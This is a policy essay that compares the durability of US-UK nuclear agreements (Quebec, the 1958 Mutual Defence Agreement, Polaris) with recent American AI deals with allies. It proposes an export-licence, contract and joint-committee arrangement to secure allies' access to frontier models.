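The US government has kept one nuclear agreement with Britain for 68 years, but it removed Britain's main safeguard from another after less than five. A promise from Washington can therefore outlast anything an AI company has signed, but it isn't safe just because a government made it. American agreements with allies on AI have so far lacked most of what kept the longer-lasting nuclear agreement going. A junior partner could also combine the two by making an agreement with Washington that covers a contract with a company. Britain did something like this for uranium in 1944 and for missiles in 1963.

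### How the Quebec Agreement failed

The United States kept its promise to seek Britain's consent before using the bomb. Britain gave that consent at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee on 4 July 1945, a month before Hiroshima.

The disputes began after the war, over information. In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Britain soon decided to build large reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. As Arneson recounts, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. Attlee argued that Britain had earned the help by giving up its own atomic projects during the war, but Britain had already given them up, so it could no longer withhold that concession.

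Secrecy made the agreement hard to replace. When the committee tried to write a new one, its American members pointed out that the United Nations Charter might require the governments to register it, which would have made it public during the UN's talks on controlling atomic energy. In April 1946 Britain suggested recording an interim arrangement in the committee's minutes, and the Americans objected to that too. Yet in January 1948, when the United States wanted new terms, it used the same method. The legal difficulty seems to have mattered less than whether Washington wanted an agreement.

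Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when it passed the restrictive Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. Members of its atomic energy committee learned of the agreement the following year. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, told them that the State Department "especially wanted to get rid of" clauses such as the British veto, and that these were now gone. He called the wartime deals "mysterious under-cover arrangements of no definable status".

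The United States had reopened negotiations mainly because it was short of uranium, and four of its five objectives concerned uranium. Since July 1946 the United States and Britain had divided new ore equally, and Britain had built up about 3,200 tons, far more than it could use. Lovett reported that the British negotiators arrived with cabinet instructions not to ship "a single pound" of it. They gave way after the Americans argued that no Western country would be secure if American bomb production slowed.

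The United States got the Belgian Congo's entire uranium output for two years and most of the British stockpile. Britain received some information in return, but Lovett expected the Americans to learn more than they shared. Britain could not bargain with the uranium again after shipping it.

### Why the 1958 agreement lasted

| | Quebec Agreement, 1943–48 | Working arrangement, from 1948 | Mutual Defence Agreement, since 1958 |
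|---|---|---|---|
| Position in US law | No statute behind it; the 1946 Act then restricted exchange | Allowed only what the 1946 Act permitted | Congress amended the Act to permit it |
| What Britain supplied | Scientists and research | Uranium | Weapons information and nuclear material |
| Standing committee | Combined Policy Committee | Combined Policy Committee | None in the text |
| Result | Britain lost its veto | The United States took most of the uranium and restricted information | Still in force |

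American law is the clearest difference between the three. The 1946 Act limited what Britain could receive until Congress loosened it in 1958. Amendments to the 1958 agreement went before Congress, so legislators could not complain that presidents had hidden the agreement. But the law only permits cooperation, so it doesn't explain why presidents of both parties kept choosing to supply Britain.

Continuing exchange helps explain why the 1958 agreement between Britain and the United States has lasted. In 1948 Britain had one large stock of uranium to offer, and the United States took it. Under the 1958 agreement both countries keep sending information and materials, so a government that stopped would lose whatever it expected to receive next. The exchange doesn't have to be equal, since Britain has received more than it has sent.

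Committees seem to have mattered least. The Combined Policy Committee could not settle the dispute over plutonium in 1946, and it recorded the end of Britain's veto in its minutes. The 1958 agreement has lasted without providing for a committee, although specialists from the two countries meet in joint working groups.

The two countries also depended on each other. Britain needed American technology and materials, while the United States used British bases for its bombers and, from 1961, for its missile submarines. They shared an enemy in the Soviet Union, which launched Sputnik, the first satellite, three weeks before Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. There are too few agreements to compare to tell how much of the 1958 agreement's success came from its design and how much from the Cold War.

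### American agreements with allies on AI

Britain's main agreement with Washington on AI is weaker than the Quebec Agreement was. The two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* creates no legal obligations and commits no money. The governments intend to promote exports of "chips, data centers, and models", but neither promises the other access to any model. They also plan to strengthen the partnership between AISI and its American counterpart, partly by exchanging staff.

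Either government can end the deal, normally on 180 days' notice if they can't agree on a date. The United States did not need to give notice when it suspended the deal in December 2025, because the deal takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement. TechInformed links this condition to a statement by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who hoped to resume work after "substantial progress" on trade. A British official called the pause "part of the shape of the negotiations", according to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*. The suspension also delayed a ministerial working group that might have discussed it. The governments had planned to set up the group within six months of the deal taking effect.

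Talks restarted in February 2026 but were still only partly revived that October. In *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, Kirkwood (2026) describes a continuing disagreement over Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax, a 2% tax on what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The United States had threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that days before Burnham took office, British diplomats assured Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms.

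A government can use a dispute about almost anything to reopen a deal on AI, which is a serious disadvantage of bargaining with Washington. An AI company can ask for cheap electricity or lighter regulation, but it can't impose tariffs on British cars.

The Technology Prosperity Deal would not have protected AISI in September 2026 even if it had been in force. Its text doesn't entitle AISI to see any model, so the White House didn't break a promise in it by asking companies to withhold new models from the institute. The deal also doesn't give Britain a special status. The United States signed one of the same name with Sweden in May 2026, according to the White House's *Technology Prosperity Deal Between the United States and Sweden* (2026).

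In June 2026, while the order against Anthropic was in force, the G7 countries discussed access for "trusted partners" as another approach. President Trump had used the same term in his executive order of 2 June on voluntary testing. Once American agencies have examined a model, the company may release it to trusted partners before releasing it to the public.

Two law firms describe the selection of partners differently. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) says companies select them "in collaboration with the government", while WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls them "government-selected". An ally would need to know which description is right before deciding whom to ask. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the government does not plan to publish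 the list of partners, so the ally also can't look up who has already qualified.

Joining other American initiatives has not brought access either. Axios reported that the EU and several European governments joined the supply-chain group Pax Silica in late June, while Washington was restricting their access to frontier models. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, wanted trusted partners to help design the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". The EU was preparing a technology dialogue with Washington on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, but it ruled out negotiating over its own laws. For now, Washington can grant a country trusted-partner status for one model and refuse it for the next.

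Britain's new defence partnership with the United States is more promising, because both countries have something to contribute. In September, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) that a Ministry of Defence taskforce would work with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to develop AI and autonomous systems that can operate together and help protect sea lanes and air space. It also disclosed that the two countries had fired an American torpedo from a British undersea drone. If both armed forces come to rely on joint systems like this one, ending the cooperation would hurt both.

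So far there is little to judge. Burnham gave no further detail in his UN speech, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (Business Quarter, 2026) notes the lack of a detailed timetable, spending commitment or list of projects. The White House's request about AISI became public two days after the announcement, so Washington evidently did not think closer military cooperation required it to let a British institute test new models.

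Burnham also wants an agreement among many more countries. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to conclude during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. It has four principles:

1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
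4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact is about safety, and none of its principles guarantees anyone access to a model. The third principle could still help AISI, because an American government that had endorsed independent checks would find it more awkward to ask companies to delay them. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

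The main difficulty is getting Washington to agree. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Trump told the UN in September, hours before Burnham spoke there, that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block the compact or insist on weaker wording.

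Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will nevertheless seek international agreement before introducing its own AI legislation. If the talks fail, this approach could leave Britain with neither the compact nor a law on testing, even though Parliament can pass such a law without Trump's consent.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

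In early December 2026 the US government gave Britain an important warning about AI, and there is no sign that the warning came from the companies Britain had signed agreements with. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the two companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not mention any other government.

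Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid and said it affected algorithms in use. Whitehouse declined to identify the algorithms and said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA", the US National Security Agency.

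This is good evidence for bargaining with Washington, because the government channel worked on a matter of national security, while Britain's memoranda with the two companies played no visible part. The companies may have told British officials privately, but neither memorandum required them to.

It also left Britain dependent on what Washington chose to share, and when. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027, while the British centre has kept its 2030 deadline for the country's highest-priority systems. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat, so the later date may be reasonable. But the public can't tell whether British officials know as much about the weaknesses as the companies do.

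American officials want the companies to keep working closely with them. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called this cooperation "essential" to national security (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). He also reminded the companies that they had promised in the recent White House Accord to act in the interest of "the American people and the world".

Intelligence sharing complicates the lesson of the nuclear agreements. British and American agencies have continuously shared intercepted messages and codebreaking work under an agreement of March 1946, which neither legislature approved and both governments kept secret until 2010. The agreement has lasted even longer than the Mutual Defence Agreement, and Congress has never passed a law to stop the exchange.

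A promise from Washington can last without a statute if both sides keep benefiting and the law doesn't interfere. Frontier models are different because the Commerce Department has already used export law to cut off foreign users. An ally that wants lasting access to them therefore has a greater need for legal protection.

### Agreements between governments that cover a company

In September 1944 Belgium agreed to give the American and British governments first refusal on uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, where the Belgian company Union Minière owned the richest known mine. The two governments' joint buying agency, the Combined Development Trust, signed a separate contract with the company's sales arm covering quantities and prices. The agreement between the governments kept the ore from other buyers.

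Britain gained more lasting leverage from buying uranium ore jointly with the United States than from its veto over the bomb. It had a claim to half the new ore in 1946, and its resulting stockpile was a large part of why the United States negotiated with it in 1947. A junior partner that shares control of a scarce supply can still bargain with that supply when the original promises fail.

Belgium did less well. The Americans and British had promised it a share, on equitable terms, in any commercial use of energy from the ore, but it did not get an agreement with the United States on civil nuclear cooperation until 1955, long after it had delivered much of the uranium. Like Britain in 1943, Belgium had agreed to supply something definite immediately in return for a benefit that was vague and would come later.

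Britain's purchase of the Polaris missile is a better model, although it followed a broken American promise. In 1960 Eisenhower agreed to let Britain buy Skybolt, a bomber-launched missile. The Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt in late 1962 because of its cost and poor test results, reasons unrelated to Britain. Macmillan then persuaded Kennedy to sell Britain the submarine-launched Polaris instead, and the two governments signed the Polaris Sales Agreement in April 1963.

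Lockheed made the Polaris missiles, but Britain bought them through the US government, paying the American price plus 5% towards development costs. Britain built its own submarines and warheads. A steering group of officials from both countries dealt with problems as the work went on. The governments later extended the agreement to Polaris's successor, Trident.

The Polaris sale avoided a weakness in the contracts that AI companies offer. If Washington forbids Anthropic to supply a foreign customer, Anthropic can say that the law prevents it from fulfilling the contract. The US government was itself the seller of Polaris, so it could not blame someone else's order. Britain also took delivery of the missiles and could have kept using them for some time even if the Americans had stopped helping.

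The data-centre arrangements in the United Arab Emirates partly follow this structure. The US and Emirati governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus together in May 2025. That November, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati group G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 and its American partners have their own contracts, which depend on Washington's permission.

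However, the permission covers the processors but not the models that run on them. If Washington ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model from Abu Dhabi, the Emirates would still have the processors and could run an open-weight model on them. They would be better off than a country that had only bought a subscription, but they would still have lost the model they wanted.

### What a three-party AI agreement would need

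An agreement between a junior partner, the US government and an AI company would need an export licence that names the partner, a contract with the company, and a joint committee. Each would address a problem that the other two can't, but each is open to a serious objection.

The licence would let the company supply frontier models to users in the named country without asking Washington each time. It should cover government bodies such as AISI as well as commercial customers. It should also say that the company needs no informal approval, so that an executive who received a request like the one in September could point to written permission. The AUKUS pact provides a precedent. In 2024 the State Department exempted much of the defence trade with Britain and Australia from licensing, after Congress passed a law for that purpose.

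The objection to relying on a licence is that Washington can revoke it as easily as grant it. Officials could also put the best models on a list of exclusions like the one in the AUKUS exemption. Accepting a licence might even weaken the ally's position. Export specialists doubt that the Commerce Department can lawfully restrict hosted models at all, and a company that applied for a licence would be conceding that it needed one.

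Congress could fix most of this by writing the exemption into law and requiring the president to give notice and reasons before suspending it. Such a law would be the nearest equivalent of the amendment that made the 1958 agreement possible. A president would still want an exception for emergencies, and would probably decide what counted as one. But Washington would have to suspend an ally's access openly, which it did not have to do when it asked companies to hold models back from AISI.

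The contract would have to make up for the ally never possessing the model. Britain had its Polaris missiles, whereas a hosted model stops working as soon as the company switches it off. The company could promise 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model for its own reasons. It could also promise that if Washington imposed a restriction, it would keep an older model running on reserved computing capacity for hospitals, ministries and other essential users. This is realistic, because Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout the June order.

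An older model would be a poor substitute in cybersecurity, where the difference between one model and the next can be very large. Reserved capacity is also expensive, and the company would pass on the cost. A government order would override the company's promise of continuity unless Washington had agreed to exempt the older model. Only Washington can make that commitment, so the ally needs it in its agreement with the US government.

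A stronger version would put a copy of the model in a data centre on the ally's territory and under the ally's control. This would be closer to the Polaris sale, but Washington would worry about theft of the model's weights. It would probably demand American guards, American software or a way to disable the copy remotely. If Washington could disable the copy, the ally would still depend on it, which the arrangement was supposed to prevent.

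The joint committee would include officials from both governments, and company staff would attend when it discussed their models. It would hear about planned restrictions before they took effect and keep a record of informal requests to companies. It could also decide what terms such as "priority access" mean in practice. When a company made a discovery like the one in cryptography, the committee would have to tell the ally within a fixed time.

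The obvious objection to a committee is that the Combined Policy Committee could not make Truman share what he didn't want to share. A committee might also be too slow for a dangerous model, since the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users only three days after the launch. American officials would also worry about discussing a new weakness with foreigners before protecting their own systems.

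A time limit would give the committee more power than its predecessor had. Any restriction on the ally could lapse after 14 days unless Washington renewed it with written reasons. Under that rule, US officials would have had to justify the June order to Britain before the end of that month, and AISI would not have waited nearly six weeks for early access without an explanation. Washington would be reluctant to accept this for its most dangerous models, because if it missed a deadline it could end up releasing a model it still thought unsafe.

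Washington might accept the rule for something smaller. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a joint AI project between the United States and its allies that starts with a pilot before governments invest more. A three-party agreement could likewise start with AISI's access to unreleased models. The White House reportedly dropped its objection to that access in October, so the agreement would only put in writing what it already allows.
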